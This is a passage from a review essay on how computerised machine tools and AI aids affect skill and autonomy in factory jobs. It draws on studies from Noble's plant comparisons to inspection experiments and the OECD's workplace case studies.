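His most useful comparison is between a GE plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The two plants were about the same size, made similar products and used the same types of CNC machine. At Lynn, operators were not allowed to edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmers were there, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, all the operators had learned programming and routinely changed the order of operations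 or rewrote parts of a program. A programmer then approved the corrected version for future use.

The same kind of machine therefore came with quite different skill requirements. It is harder to tell why, because Kongsberg had a powerful union with its own specialist in computer systems, but also state ownership and a national law that encouraged workers' participation. Noble called Kongsberg unusual even for Norway.

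Critics also doubted that his American plants were typical. B. Kuttner, who ran a tooling company in Michigan, wrote in a letter answered by the reviewer James Fallows that aerospace bureaucracies had less than 10% of numerically controlled machines. He said most were in small workshops, where he thought they raised workers' skills. Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but larger studies supported part of what he said.

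In 1986, Maryellen Kelley reviewed case studies from several countries and found neither a dominant pattern of deskilling nor a general rise in skill. Job design varied with the form of the technology, industrial relations, how a plant had previously organised work, and unexpected technical problems. Chiles (1986) found that German companies made more use of advanced shop-floor skills with computer-controlled machines than British companies.

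Case studies can't show how common each arrangement is, so Kelley used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers in 21 US industries. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she compared plants that let blue-collar workers program with plants that did not. The technology and the product market did not by themselves explain the difference. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program, even after she allowed for technical and economic conditions. One likely reason is that a small shop has too little programming work to justify a separate office. If so, the firm's small size protects the machinist's skill, and that protection could disappear as the firm grows.

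Keeping programming in an office may also have been inefficient. In a later study, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines more efficiently when production workers did more of the programming. This fits Noble's account of idle machines at Lynn, though well-run plants may simply have been more willing to trust workers with programming.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, conducted case studies of plants for its 1984 report *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*. It found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one, but maintaining one was more challenging. A plant could therefore deskill its operators while upskilling its technicians.

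### Reasoning from data in pulp and paper mills

In her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, Shoshana Zuboff described how computers changed the way operators knew what was happening in continuous processes such as papermaking. According to her website, her research consisted of multi-year studies in factories, offices and other workplaces that had recently moved to computer-based work.

Experienced mill operators had judged the process through their senses. They could estimate the moisture in a roll of pulp by slapping it, for example, but often could not explain how they knew. After the company moved them into control rooms, they had to infer the state of material they no longer touched from temperatures, flows and pressures on a screen. Zuboff called the older ability action-centred skill and the newer one, explicit reasoning from abstract data, intellective skill. Many operators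 felt cut off from the process and at first didn't trust the screens.

Zuboff also argued that computers differ from earlier machines because they produce information about the work as well as doing it. A valve controller, for example, opens the valve and records when it did so and how the pressure changed. Managers can use such a system just to replace human effort, or they can also let workers learn from the record, which she called "informating".

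At a mill she named Tiger Creek, the computer system was initially open to everyone, so production workers could see the same costs and prices as their managers. They used the figures to make very profitable changes to the process. Some managers saw this as a threat to their authority, and the open access did not last. Operators who have the data but no authority to act on it have little use for intellective skill, so the same system can make a job richer or narrower.

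Zuboff relied on observation and interviews, which are well suited to showing how people understood their work. She did not test whether operators ran the process better or worse than before. The operators she studied had also learned the process by hand, so they could connect a number on the screen with something they had once felt. Their successors would not have that experience, as Bainbridge had warned.

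### Faster setups in valve plants

By the late 1990s, most US valve makers used CNC machines. In *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) studied what happened when these firms bought better ones. They chose a single industry so that they could compare plants doing similar work. They visited five plants and then surveyed 212 by telephone, about half of all US valve plants with more than 20 employees. Managers reported how long it took to make their main product in 1997 and in 2002, and what equipment they had added.

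Bartel and colleagues reported average reductions of 68% in setup time, 37% in running time and 33% in inspection time. These figures are differences in logarithms, so the typical reductions in ordinary percentages were nearer 49%, 31% and 28%. The changes varied considerably between plants, and a third of the plants reported no change in setup time.

Each technology was associated with time savings only in the stages of production where plants used it. Better CNC machines were associated with shorter setups and runs but not faster inspection, while automatic inspection sensors were associated only with faster inspection. Good management is therefore a less likely explanation for the results, because a better-managed plant would probably have improved at every stage.

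Shorter setups save more time per valve in small batches, because the setup time is spread over fewer valves. If setup falls from eight hours to four, a plant saves 1.2 minutes per valve in a batch of 200 standard valves and 24 minutes per valve in a batch of ten custom ones. This makes custom work relatively cheaper, and plants that bought new CNC machines were more likely to move towards it. The need for skilled operators could rise or fall, because each setup takes less of their time but a plant that makes more custom valves needs more setups.

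To find out which effect was stronger, the researchers asked whether mathematics, computing, programming, problem-solving and engineering knowledge had become more or less important for machine operators since 1997. Most plants said that each skill had become more important, and plants that had bought new CNC machines were especially likely to say this of every skill except mathematics. In a follow-up, Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues (2009) found similar increases in skill requirements in the United Kingdom.

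This is some of the best evidence that computerised machines can upskill production jobs, because it compares the same occupation over time. But the survey's list of skills left out positioning a part and choosing a cutting tool, which the researchers' own interviews suggested the new machines had taken over, so it could detect skills that operators gained but not ones they lost. The survey also relied on managers' opinions of what had become important and did not measure how long a newcomer took to learn the job.

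In plants that bought new CNC machines, the number of CNC operators rose by about one on average, while the number of other production workers fell by 14. The remaining jobs may have required more skill, but many people in the plant did not get one of them. Some of the apparent upskilling was therefore a change in the makeup of the workforce.

### Tools for knowing and tools for asking

The valve study treated computers as part of the production equipment. But a computer can also help a worker find an answer or send the question to a superior, and these two uses may have opposite effects on autonomy. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) starts from a firm's trade-off between paying for workers to learn how to deal with a problem and having them ask a manager each time.

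Let *a* be the cost of teaching a worker to handle one more type of problem, *f* the frequency of that problem, *h* the manager's time per question and *m* the cost of that time. It pays to teach the worker if

*a* < *f* × *h* × *m*

Suppose a fault occurs ten times a month, each call to a manager takes 15 minutes, and the manager's time costs $60 an hour. The calls cost $150 a month, so if training costs the equivalent of $100 a month, the worker should learn to fix the fault. If a video link cuts each call to five minutes, the calls cost only $50 a month, and the firm will prefer to leave the decision to the manager. If a searchable manual then cuts the cost of training to $40 a month, it makes sense to give the decision back to the worker.

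Bloom and colleagues studied about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, using interviews with plant managers and records of each firm's software. They counted workers as autonomous if they mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task. Firms whose plants used computer-aided design and manufacturing software (CAD/CAM), which helps workers and engineers solve production problems, were more likely to give workers this autonomy. Firms with intranets, the internal networks that link a firm's sites, were less likely to do so.

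The result for intranets is much weaker for workers than for managers. Plant managers had significantly less say over investment, hiring and products in firms with intranets. The estimate for production workers was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The CAD/CAM result is clearer but small, with a 60% increase in use associated with an estimated 1.6% increase in worker autonomy. It is also a correlation, and firms that already trusted their workers may have been more willing to buy such software.

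Their model also covers machines that solve problems themselves. These leave workers with fewer decisions to make, however easy it is to learn or to ask for help. The positive result for CAD/CAM suggests that in the 2000s this software mostly helped people make decisions rather than making decisions for them.

### How far the findings apply to machine learning

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that plants can build different jobs around the same equipment. Managers can lock or unlock the settings of an AI weld controller, just as they could with a CNC machine. But the Kongsberg arrangement would be harder to copy, because an operator who knows the language can read a CNC program and change one line, while nobody can usefully edit the millions of numbers inside a neural network by hand. Operators have to influence an AI system in other ways, such as overriding its decisions or helping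 to retrain it.

It is less safe to assume that operators will keep their skills because the machines need constant correction. In 1979 Noble dismissed as experimental the machines that could sense and correct for tool wear and rough castings. Learned controllers aim to make such adjustments automatically. If they work reliably, managers will lose the practical reason that forced many of them to put skilled people on numerically controlled machines, but they will still need such people if a model fails whenever the material changes.

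As in the task model, earlier computers left workers the judgments that nobody could write down as rules. The engineers who developed numerical control at first thought they could easily reproduce a machinist's skill, but soon found that they could not. Bartel and colleagues attributed the growing demand for problem-solving partly to patterns too subtle for computers to recognise. Inspection cameras can now recognise many such patterns. The upskilling in valve plants is therefore weak evidence that inspectors will keep the most skilled part of their job as AI is introduced.

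Record-playback is the closest precedent for training a model on inspectors' labels, because it also captured skill from a worker's performance without written rules. But a recording could reproduce only the part the machinist had made, so the firm needed the machinist again for the next design. A trained model can classify new castings, so the plant may need its experienced inspectors much less once they have labelled the first images.

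AI can also take over some of the reasoning that Zuboff's operators had to learn. A technician needs to interpret data when a predictive maintenance system shows the vibration readings behind an alert, but perhaps not when it only issues an instruction to replace a bearing.

Bloom and colleagues' distinction is useful here, although a single AI product can fit both categories. A language-model assistant that explains a fault code makes it easier for the operator to know what to do. If it also sends a summary to a remote engineer, it makes asking for help easier. If it resets the machine itself, the operator may not need to make a decision.

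## Experiments with AI aids for inspectors, assemblers and operators

The plants in most studies of computer-controlled machines had chosen their own equipment and job rules, so researchers could rarely tell what had caused the differences between them. Random assignment avoids this problem. If researchers toss a coin to decide which inspectors see an AI model's explanations, the two groups should be similar on average in experience, eyesight and attitude to computers. If one group then does better by more than chance would produce, the explanations are the likely cause.

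An experiment of this kind can show whether an aid changes how well people work, how much they learn or how much freedom they feel they have, but not how a plant will later redesign the job. A trial that lasts an afternoon leaves pay grades, staffing and the right to override the system unchanged, and managers may change all of these after buying it. If a trial finds that an aid lets novices inspect as well as veterans, the plant may respond by replacing the veterans or by giving them harder work.

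Many trials also measure people only while they have the aid, so they can't detect skill decay or show what anyone has learned.

### Finding defects in circuit boards

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether inspectors do better when an AI system shows them where it has detected a possible defect. They ran the trial in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards from photographs. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. The task copied an existing inspection job at Siemens, and workers could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one.

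Every worker also saw a score between 0 and 100 from an AI model. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the model could make mistakes, but did not say how often it made them. One randomly chosen group saw only this score, a setup the researchers call black-box AI because workers could not see the reason for the score. The other group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that seemed to differ from a faultless board. The scores were identical for both groups.

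The researchers invited everyone available on one shift, and 56 people took part. Six ran out of time, and the researchers excluded two more for not doing the task properly. The remaining 48 made 9,600 assessments. They averaged 13.8 years of work experience, and some were quality engineers or team leaders, so they were probably more expert than a typical group of line inspectors.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would score 50%.

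| | Workers with black-box AI | Workers with AI and heatmaps | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds | – |

The heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points without slowing them down. Workers who saw only the score did worse on average than the model alone, while 73.1% of those with heatmaps did better than the model.

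The overruling rates come from very few boards, so they are limited evidence that workers' judgment still matters. The model's accuracy figures imply that it got only five of the 200 boards wrong, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. The average worker with heatmaps corrected about 4.8 of these five mistakes, and the average worker without them about 4.3. The difference was much larger on the 195 boards that the model judged correctly, where workers without heatmaps wrongly overruled it on about 13 boards on average, compared with about three for workers with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore helped mostly by stopping people from rejecting correct predictions.

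Senoner and colleagues conclude that workers' knowledge can improve on an AI-only system. Their results support this, but the margin is small. The average worker with heatmaps rejected almost the same share of defective boards as the model alone, and did better only by approving some good boards that the model had flagged. A manager who wanted to save money might have a person inspect only the 29 flagged boards. That would be a narrower job than inspecting all 200, and the two defects the model missed would get through.

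The researchers also gave the task to people recruited online who were not inspectors. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory workers. This suggests that a person needs little knowledge of circuit boards to benefit from a heatmap, though it doesn't show that the two groups inspected equally well. If such aids also brought newcomers close to the level of experienced inspectors, a plant could shorten training, which would deskill the job even though the work had become more accurate.

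Heatmaps may also make a wrong prediction look convincing. In a parallel trial, 113 radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists who had heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who saw only a score. The circuit board task may have been easier to check because workers had a faultless board to look at.

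No group of factory workers inspected the boards without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved on their ordinary work. Defects were also more common than these workers usually see. This probably made it easier to stay alert than on a real line, where Bainbridge's point about the limits of human vigilance applies more strongly. Most importantly for the question of deskilling, Senoner and colleagues measured performance with the aid but did not test retained skill, so workers who used the heatmaps might have become better or worse at finding defects unaided, or stayed the same.

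### Judging an assembly aid from a video

Walczok and Bipp (2023), in *Investigating the effect of intelligent assistance systems on motivational work characteristics*, asked how a projector-based assistance system would affect the content of an assembly job. The system films the worker's hands, tracks their eyes and projects a short video of each step onto the bench. The video lights up green if the step is done correctly and red if not. The system uses machine learning to pick up new assembly sequences from a person's demonstration.

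The researchers recruited 203 people in Germany and Britain with experience in manufacturing, assembly or a craft, and asked them to imagine working at an assembly station. Each person read a one-page description, watched a video of about one minute and rated the job on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the participants, 66 were randomly chosen to see the station without the system and the other 137 saw it with the system, but none of them used the system themselves.

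| Job feature | Rating without the system | Rating with the system | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy over scheduling | 2.13 | 1.85 | No |
| Autonomy over decisions | 1.70 | 1.73 | No |
| Autonomy over methods | 1.80 | 1.76 | No |
| Feedback from the job | 2.87 | 3.76 | Yes |
| Information processing | 1.75 | 2.06 | Yes |
| Complexity | 1.60 | 1.69 | No |
| Problem-solving | 1.55 | 1.62 | No |
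| Variety of skills | 1.94 | 1.89 | No |
| Specialised knowledge | 2.02 | 2.16 | No |

The large rise in feedback is unsurprising because the system marks every step as right or wrong. Participants also thought the worker would have slightly more information to process. This suggests that the system might not reduce mental effort, which was its main purpose.

Walczok and Bipp had expected all three kinds of autonomy to fall. They explain the lack of a clear fall by noting that ordinary assembly work is already highly standardised. If assemblers must already follow a paper sheet that sets the order of steps, the tools and the method, projecting the same instructions removes very little official freedom. Autonomy ratings without the system were already close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to drop. Ratings of complexity and problem-solving also had little room to drop, because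 the researchers had chosen a very simple assembly task.

Their conclusion that firms had no cause for alarm about the system's effect on skill requirements is too reassuring. When a job already scores 1.6 out of 5 for complexity, a study can barely detect deskilling, and the result may not apply to a technician who assembles complicated machines from drawings. The lack of a significant result for scheduling also does not show that autonomy was unaffected, because the figures are compatible with anything from almost no change to a fall of more than half a point.

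Assemblers can also have unofficial freedom that a short video does not show. They may swap two steps because it is more comfortable, or work ahead to get a few minutes' rest. A camera that checks each hand movement could end this freedom, much as managers ended machinists' control of speed by locking the dials on numerically controlled machines.

Walczok and Bipp also tried to test whether voluntary use makes a difference. They told some participants that the worker could switch the system off at any time, but these participants did not rate autonomy over methods significantly higher than the others who had the system. The researchers therefore combined the two groups. They suggest that the other participants may have assumed that they could switch it off too.

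In a real plant, this assumption can be wrong. Willemsen, Kranz and colleagues (2025), in *Produktiv und zufrieden mit KI-basierter Assistenz?*, observed jobs at a German pump maker before and after it introduced two AI aids. The assembly aid was linked to the company's order records so that assemblers could not build a pump without it, and the researchers judged that assemblers' autonomy had fallen. The other aid suggested corrections when measurements of machined parts began to drift, and operators could decide whether to use them. Operators could also now make adjustments for which they had previously called a machine setter. The study was not an experiment, and the researchers observed only one or two people at each stage, but it shows how a company's rules about an aid can change a job in ways that a one-minute video would not show.

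Those rules may affect autonomy more than the display does. Willemsen and colleagues cite a 2025 questionnaire study by Burgert and colleagues, in which production and logistics workers felt more autonomous when they had a right to veto a digital system's instructions.

### Taking the instructions away

An assistance system might teach a worker the job or make learning it unnecessary. Several experiments have tested which happens by removing the instructions after training. Most used augmented reality, which overlays digital guidance on the workplace through a projector or headset. The guidance did not always involve machine learning, so these experiments show how step-by-step instruction affects learning, whether or not AI produces it.

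*Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work* (Büttner, Prilla and Röcker, 2020) compared projected instructions with a personal trainer and a paper manual. The 24 participants, mostly students, learned to build a pneumatic model from a construction kit in 23 steps. The projector highlighted the right parts, showed a video of each step and warned of errors. An assistant secretly operated it because the researchers' automatic hand tracking was not reliable enough. Everyone practised until they could build the model from memory, which took about 40 minutes in all three groups.

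A day later, the participants built the model without help. Those who had learned from the trainer made 0.9 errors on average, compared with 4.4 after projected instructions and 5.6 after the paper manual. The difference between the projector and the manual was not statistically significant. Participants who made errors then received more training. A week after the first session, the three groups averaged between 2.0 and 2.8 errors, with no significant difference between them.

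The result after a day is the better test of the training methods, because the extra practice probably evened out the groups before the final test. That result suggests a good human trainer leaves people with more skill than a projector does. The comparison with paper is slightly unfair to the projector, however, because the researchers excluded two people in the paper group who had learned the task wrongly without noticing. The projector would have caught these mistakes immediately. The researchers also excluded one person from the projector group who did not learn the task in time.

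Welding is a harder test of whether guidance transfers to unaided work, because the welder has to control the torch's movement continuously. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet to show novices whether their speed, torch angles and distance from the metal were within a target range. Twenty-four people with no welding training learned with this guidance and with instructional videos, half starting with each. After each kind of training, they welded six lines without live feedback.

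The first of these tests is the fairest comparison because each person had experienced only one method. Those who had trained with the headset kept closer to the targets than those who had watched videos (*p* = 0.032), mainly because they controlled their speed and one of the torch angles better. They showed no clear advantage in keeping the right distance. They kept their skill when they moved on to the videos.

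The group that started with videos improved between its two tests, and some of the improvement may have come from extra practice. Xu and colleagues also describe this difference as a drop in performance when the headset's support was removed, but the group took its video test before it had used the headset. The session lasted about 90 minutes, so the experiment shows that novices could weld without the guidance immediately afterwards, but not that they would still have the skill a week later. The researchers scored the movement of the torch, which the headset had directly guided, rather than the strength of the welds.

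People may soon stop needing guidance on tasks they repeat. *Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which people assembled part of a marine engine three times on separate days, using either a headset or paper instructions, and then switched to the other method for a final assembly. The headset reduced errors by 31% to 84%, but most participants said they no longer needed it after two or three assemblies. The researchers did not report testing this by having people work without instructions.

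Guidance can become a hindrance. *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (2023) cites an experiment in which 30 inexperienced people did a complex manual task with or without an assistance system that used deep learning to recognise the current step. The group with the system was faster for the first 13 repetitions, but the group without it did better after that.

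In *One Size does not Fit All*, Kosch, Funk and colleagues (2017) report a similar pattern from a long-term industrial study in which workers assembled engine starters with projected instructions. New workers found the projections useful at first, then distracting. They assembled faster and made fewer errors after the researchers removed the projections, though some of this improvement could have come from practice. Experienced workers were slower with the projections from the start and reported a higher workload, because they had to interpret instructions for a job they already knew. Kosch and colleagues recommend turning the projections off after a number of correct steps and turning them back on when a camera detects errors.

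Workers with cognitive impairments were an exception. They did best with continuous projections, and some could use them to assemble products of up to 48 parts. An aid that lowers the skill a job requires may make the job possible for these workers.

These experiments suggest that guidance does not stop people from learning a task that they repeat. They are weaker evidence about plants where the product changes constantly, which is where a permanent assistance system makes most sense. An assembler who builds 50 variants, each twice a month, may never repeat one often enough to stop needing the projector. Participants in Büttner and colleagues' experiment were also told to memorise the task, whereas a worker with a production target has little reason to memorise steps that will appear on the bench anyway. To test for dependence on the system, researchers would need to remove it after months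 of ordinary production.

### Warnings and chat assistants for operators

Operators who use decision support have to decide whether to believe a warning. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) reports a test of this with three experienced press-line operators in car manufacturing. They dealt with four faults, based on data from a hydraulic press, at a simulated control panel. One display gave only a warning and an error code. The other also gave the cause, an indication of the model's confidence and a recommended action.

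Apak reports that operators worked harder to interpret the bare warnings and trusted them inconsistently, sometimes hesitating to act. Their trust was steadier when the display showed reasons. This is plausible and fits the finding that circuit board inspectors without heatmaps often rejected correct predictions, but the evidence is very weak. The paper gives no figures for the operators' speed, accuracy, workload or trust, although Apak measured all four. The operators also saw the same faults on both displays, so they may have remembered some of the answers.

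Apak also concludes, much as Bainbridge argued, that more automation reduces mental workload but makes operators worse at handling unusual situations. The experiment can't support that conclusion because it compared two ways of presenting a recommendation and did not vary how much of the work was automated.

The evidence on language-model assistants is even more preliminary. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) describes an assistant that answers questions using equipment manuals from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In what the researchers called an informal study, three staff members with experience of manufacturing equipment rated its answers to six prepared questions, two on how to use equipment, two on troubleshooting, and two on safety and machine specifications.

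Such ratings can help developers improve the answers, but they don't show whether an operator would fix a machine faster with the assistant. Experienced staff may also notice a wrong answer that a newcomer would follow. A more informative trial would randomly assign the assistant to some technicians and give everyone the same faults to repair. A month later, the researchers could give both groups similar faults without the assistant to see which group had learned more about the machine.

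### Testing skill before and after

Researchers can directly measure what people learn from an AI aid by comparing their unaided decisions before and after they use it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) did this outside factories in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people online to choose the best exercise for fictional characters with different goals and fitness levels. Participants made five choices unaided, then 14 either alone or with one of several kinds of AI help, and then another five unaided.

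Some people saw a recommendation with ordinary reasons for it. Others saw a contrastive explanation, which compares the recommendation with the answer most people would give. For example, it might explain why pilates suits a character better than resistance training, which many people would choose. After adjusting for differences in the first round, people who had worked alone got 32% of the final questions right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 47% after contrastive ones. People did significantly better after contrastive explanations than in either other group, but the difference between ordinary explanations and working alone was not statistically significant.

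People given ordinary explanations were about as accurate while using the AI as people given contrastive ones, but they learned less, so accuracy with the aid was a poor guide to learning. Both groups followed the AI about 58% of the time when it was wrong, which shows that people can learn from an aid and still rely on it too much.

The heatmaps at Siemens were closer to ordinary explanations, because they marked a suspicious area without indicating why an inspector might wrongly pass it. Inspectors may still have learned from them, since choosing an exercise is very different from inspecting a circuit board. But the same kind of test would work in a factory. Inspectors could first examine a set of boards unaided. A random half would then use the AI for several months while the others continued without it, and both groups would inspect a new set unaided. If the AI group had fallen behind,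 that would be good evidence of skill decay. Adding a third group that used the AI but inspected by hand for part of each shift could test whether Bainbridge's remedy works.

Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent participants felt after using the AI and how much they had learned, so a questionnaire could not replace the unaided test.

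## Case studies of skill in plants that installed AI

For a case study, researchers find a plant that already uses an AI system and ask people there how a job has changed. They can learn who now does the job, how long newcomers train for it and what they earn. However, they have no comparison group and usually have to rely on someone's memory of the old job.

The largest collection of such studies is the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023), which analysed 96 cases from Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fifty were in manufacturing, 38 in finance, seven in energy and one in logistics. National research teams did the interviews in 2021 and 2022, so the findings predate the spread of language-model assistants such as ChatGPT.

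### How the OECD chose its cases

The teams found firms through personal contacts, LinkedIn, AI vendors and trade unions, and asked each firm to suggest AI systems that had affected its workforce. If a firm had several, the OECD advised the teams to pick the most interesting one for a study of jobs, such as the one that replaced or assisted workers the most. That advice probably makes changes in work look more common than they are among AI systems generally. Voluntary recruitment probably makes the changes look more positive, since a firm whose system had failed or led to job losses had little reason to take part. Several teams warned the OECD about this, and Milanez acknowledges that the research design could do little to prevent it.

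The definition of AI was also broad. Milanez describes one Canadian manufacturer's system as computerised numerical control for cutting metal, a technology the plants in Noble's study already had in the 1970s.

Managers, personnel staff and people in charge of introducing the AI gave 60% of the 343 interviews. Workers gave 17% (57 interviews) and their representatives another 9%. When the teams asked to speak to workers, some firms did not reply, some said it would add nothing, and some manufacturers said that production workers could not easily leave their work for a video call. With so few worker interviews, the researchers probably spoke to nobody who did the job in many of the 96 cases. Their findings on skill therefore mostly reflect the views of managers, who may not know about all the small corrections that an experienced operator makes. Milanez notes that AI developers and project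 leaders were far more positive about the effects on workers than the workers were.

### How often skill requirements changed

Interviewees reported that skill requirements had stayed the same in 59% of case studies, risen in 30% and fallen in 9%. These percentages combine manufacturing with finance and a few other cases, so the 9% understates the decreases in factories, where they were concentrated. If all of the decreases, about nine of the 96 case studies, were in manufacturing, requirements fell in 18% of the factory cases. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Milanez also describes a few finance jobs that lost skills. The 30% may be too high for factories, since one common kind of increase, in which AI took over simple tasks and staff spent more time on difficult ones, occurred mainly in finance.

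Milanez gives three reasons why skill requirements so often stayed the same. Some systems barely changed the worker's tasks. Others took over a task completely, but workers filled the time with tasks they already knew. At a Canadian car plant, for example, cameras took over monitoring and reordering parts along the line from assemblers, who then spent more time assembling. The third reason is that many interviewees did not count learning to use a new screen as a change in skill. A developer at a Japanese manufacturer said that staff needed to do little more than click a mouse.

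Some of the reported increases in skill were among people who had moved to a different job. For example, an Austrian car manufacturer installed a camera system to check the dimensions of vehicle bodies. Workers used to measure a random sample by hand. They now measure only the bodies that the system flags, so the plant needs far fewer workers for inspection. The company and its works council, which employees elect to represent them, encouraged these workers to train for other posts, and those who gained technicians' skills earned more. These moves changed the makeup of the workforce but not the skill that the inspection job requires.

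A German maker of home appliances is a better example of upskilling. Its AI system collects data from stations along the assembly line, detects anomalies and suggests probable causes. Staff previously looked for problems in spreadsheets or inspected the line themselves. Production planners now have to supply the system with suitable data and adapt the production equipment, which requires some knowledge of AI and data engineering and a thorough understanding of the software. These added requirements apply to planners rather than to the people who assemble the appliances.

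### Plants where the job became simpler

The most detailed case of deskilling comes from an Austrian manufacturer of steel rods for oil drilling. The walls of a rod have to be equally thick all round, and a worker used to correct deviations by hand on a straightening machine. Getting a feel for the process took weeks or months. The new machine measures the rod, finds where it deviates and adjusts the pressure at particular points until the rod meets the standard. The worker loads the rod, starts the machine and unloads the rod. For a new type of part, the worker also enters the length, diameter and points to measure. People can learn this in less than a day.

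Milanez counts entering the measurements as a new task, and workers received training for it. But the training replaced a much longer apprenticeship in judging the metal, so the job required less skill than before. According to a production manager, the company deliberately kept the existing workers away from the new machines to avoid conflict, because they were attached to the old way of working. It moved about 80% of them to other departments, the rest retired, and young recruits took over the simpler job. The manager may have described the older workers' attitudes fairly, but Milanez has no first-hand accounts from those who were sceptical of AI. If the machine failed, the workers who could straighten a rod by hand would be elsewhere in the company or retired.

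The job also improved in some ways. Workers now stand behind a barrier, which has reduced accidents, and they feel less anxious because they are no longer responsible for faults in the rods.

At a US electronics manufacturer, workers used to apply putty by hand to circuit boards for radios. They had to use enough to conduct heat away from the components without letting it touch neighboring parts. A vision system now estimates how much putty is on the board, and a machine applies it. A manager said that people would eventually be needed only for jobs such as changing the bucket or the nozzle, and that "no judgment is involved in this". This was partly a forecast, since the company had not finished automating. In what appears to be the same plant, an engineer still oversees the machines and adjusts them when problems arise. Managers told the workers they would be able to move up to a higher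 level of decision-making, but Milanez does not report how many did.

A Canadian firm that makes glass tiles designed its system around a lack of skilled applicants. Workers used to measure and cut the glass by hand. A robot now does both, while workers load the material and watch the output. The owner said he assumed he would be hiring unskilled people, so he wanted machines that almost anyone could run. "The skill is built into the machine, not into the person," he explained. Braverman would have expected a manager to want this, although the owner gave recruitment as his reason and did not mention control over the pace of work.

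### Plants where workers kept the task

An Austrian manufacturer gave its maintenance technicians a tool that searches records of past faults and repairs. Technicians used to check a broken machine one component at a time. Now they describe the problem, and the tool suggests likely causes and solutions. They still have to decide whether a suggestion makes sense and carry out the repair. One technician said that searching for a fault while everyone waited for the plant to restart had been frustrating, and that the suggestions let the team work more calmly.

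Milanez classifies this as a technology that complements workers, and interviewees reported quicker and more accurate repairs. The interviews do not show how it affects skill in the long run. A technician who gets the right answer from the tool has less reason to work through the machine's logic, and the company could eventually hire people who know less about the machine. But a newcomer who sees how colleagues solved hundreds of earlier faults might learn faster than before.

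The other example is a US manufacturer of medical devices. To make one component, assemblers fit a fine wire mesh over a part so that it sits correctly on a series of notches, and an oven then fuses the two together. The mesh is so small that mistakes are hard to see. The company installed a screen that shows a magnified live video of the work with a digital overlay, so assemblers can check each notch and correct the mesh before fusing. The scrap rate fell from 50% to 48%.

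The plant therefore got 52 good components from every 100 started, up from 50, which Milanez says saved a substantial amount of money. But nearly half the components still failed. The overlay solved only a small part of what makes this work difficult, so the plant still depends on the assemblers' dexterity and judgment. This is a convincing case of unchanged skill requirements, although the overlay had not achieved very much.

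### Plants that kept skilled workers in reserve

An aerospace manufacturer automated most of the inspection of new turbine blades for jet engines. A robot arm turns each blade in front of a camera inside an enclosed cell. Software looks for surface anomalies, classifies them and recommends whether the blade can be repaired. Inspectors used to do this by eye, sitting in a darkened room for long periods with a magnifying lens. One of the lead inspectors joined the development team for the whole project because the system needed correctly labeled defects to learn from.

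People now load and unload the blades and verify the output, while skilled inspectors manually examine the minority of blades that the system cannot classify. The company expects to need fewer inspectors but wants to keep an experienced core, because without them nobody could tell whether the machine was inspecting correctly. In terms of the expertise model, these inspectors' average task now requires more expertise because the system has taken over the easier blades. Someone who only loads the cell has a much simpler job than the old inspectors did.

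A US tyre manufacturer uses an algorithm that continually adjusts a machine to keep it within a set tolerance, and stops the machine or sounds an alarm if it exceeds that tolerance. Faulty tyres would expose the company to major legal claims. A manager said the firm had to maintain its employees' competence and valued operators with 30 years of experience, because even a fully automated factory needs someone who can fix the machines.

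Both cases mainly record what managers intended. Neither explains how the skilled workers will stay in practice or be replaced. The tyre company's veterans learned their trade before the algorithm arrived, so the loss of skill may not become visible until they leave, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. Milanez's interviews covered changes in employment for up to a year after a system's introduction, and many of the systems had been running for only one to three years. These periods are too short to show whether a reserve of skill lasts.

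A personnel manager at an Austrian insurance company said the firm was keeping some staff able to index documents by hand, because that ability would otherwise disappear within two years. But the manager added that the longer the AI ran reliably, the less the firm would need this backup. Singh and colleagues' model predicts the same where workers cannot easily change employer. If factory managers reason this way, the reserve of skilled inspectors may be temporary.

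### Why the results differed

What happened to the hardest part of the old task explains the differences better than the type of technology does. The putty line, the medical-device plant and the turbine-blade plant all used image recognition.

| Plant | Hardest part of the old task | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Steel rods, Austria | Judging where and how hard to press | The machine |
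| Circuit boards, US | Applying the right amount of putty | The machine, with an engineer for problems |
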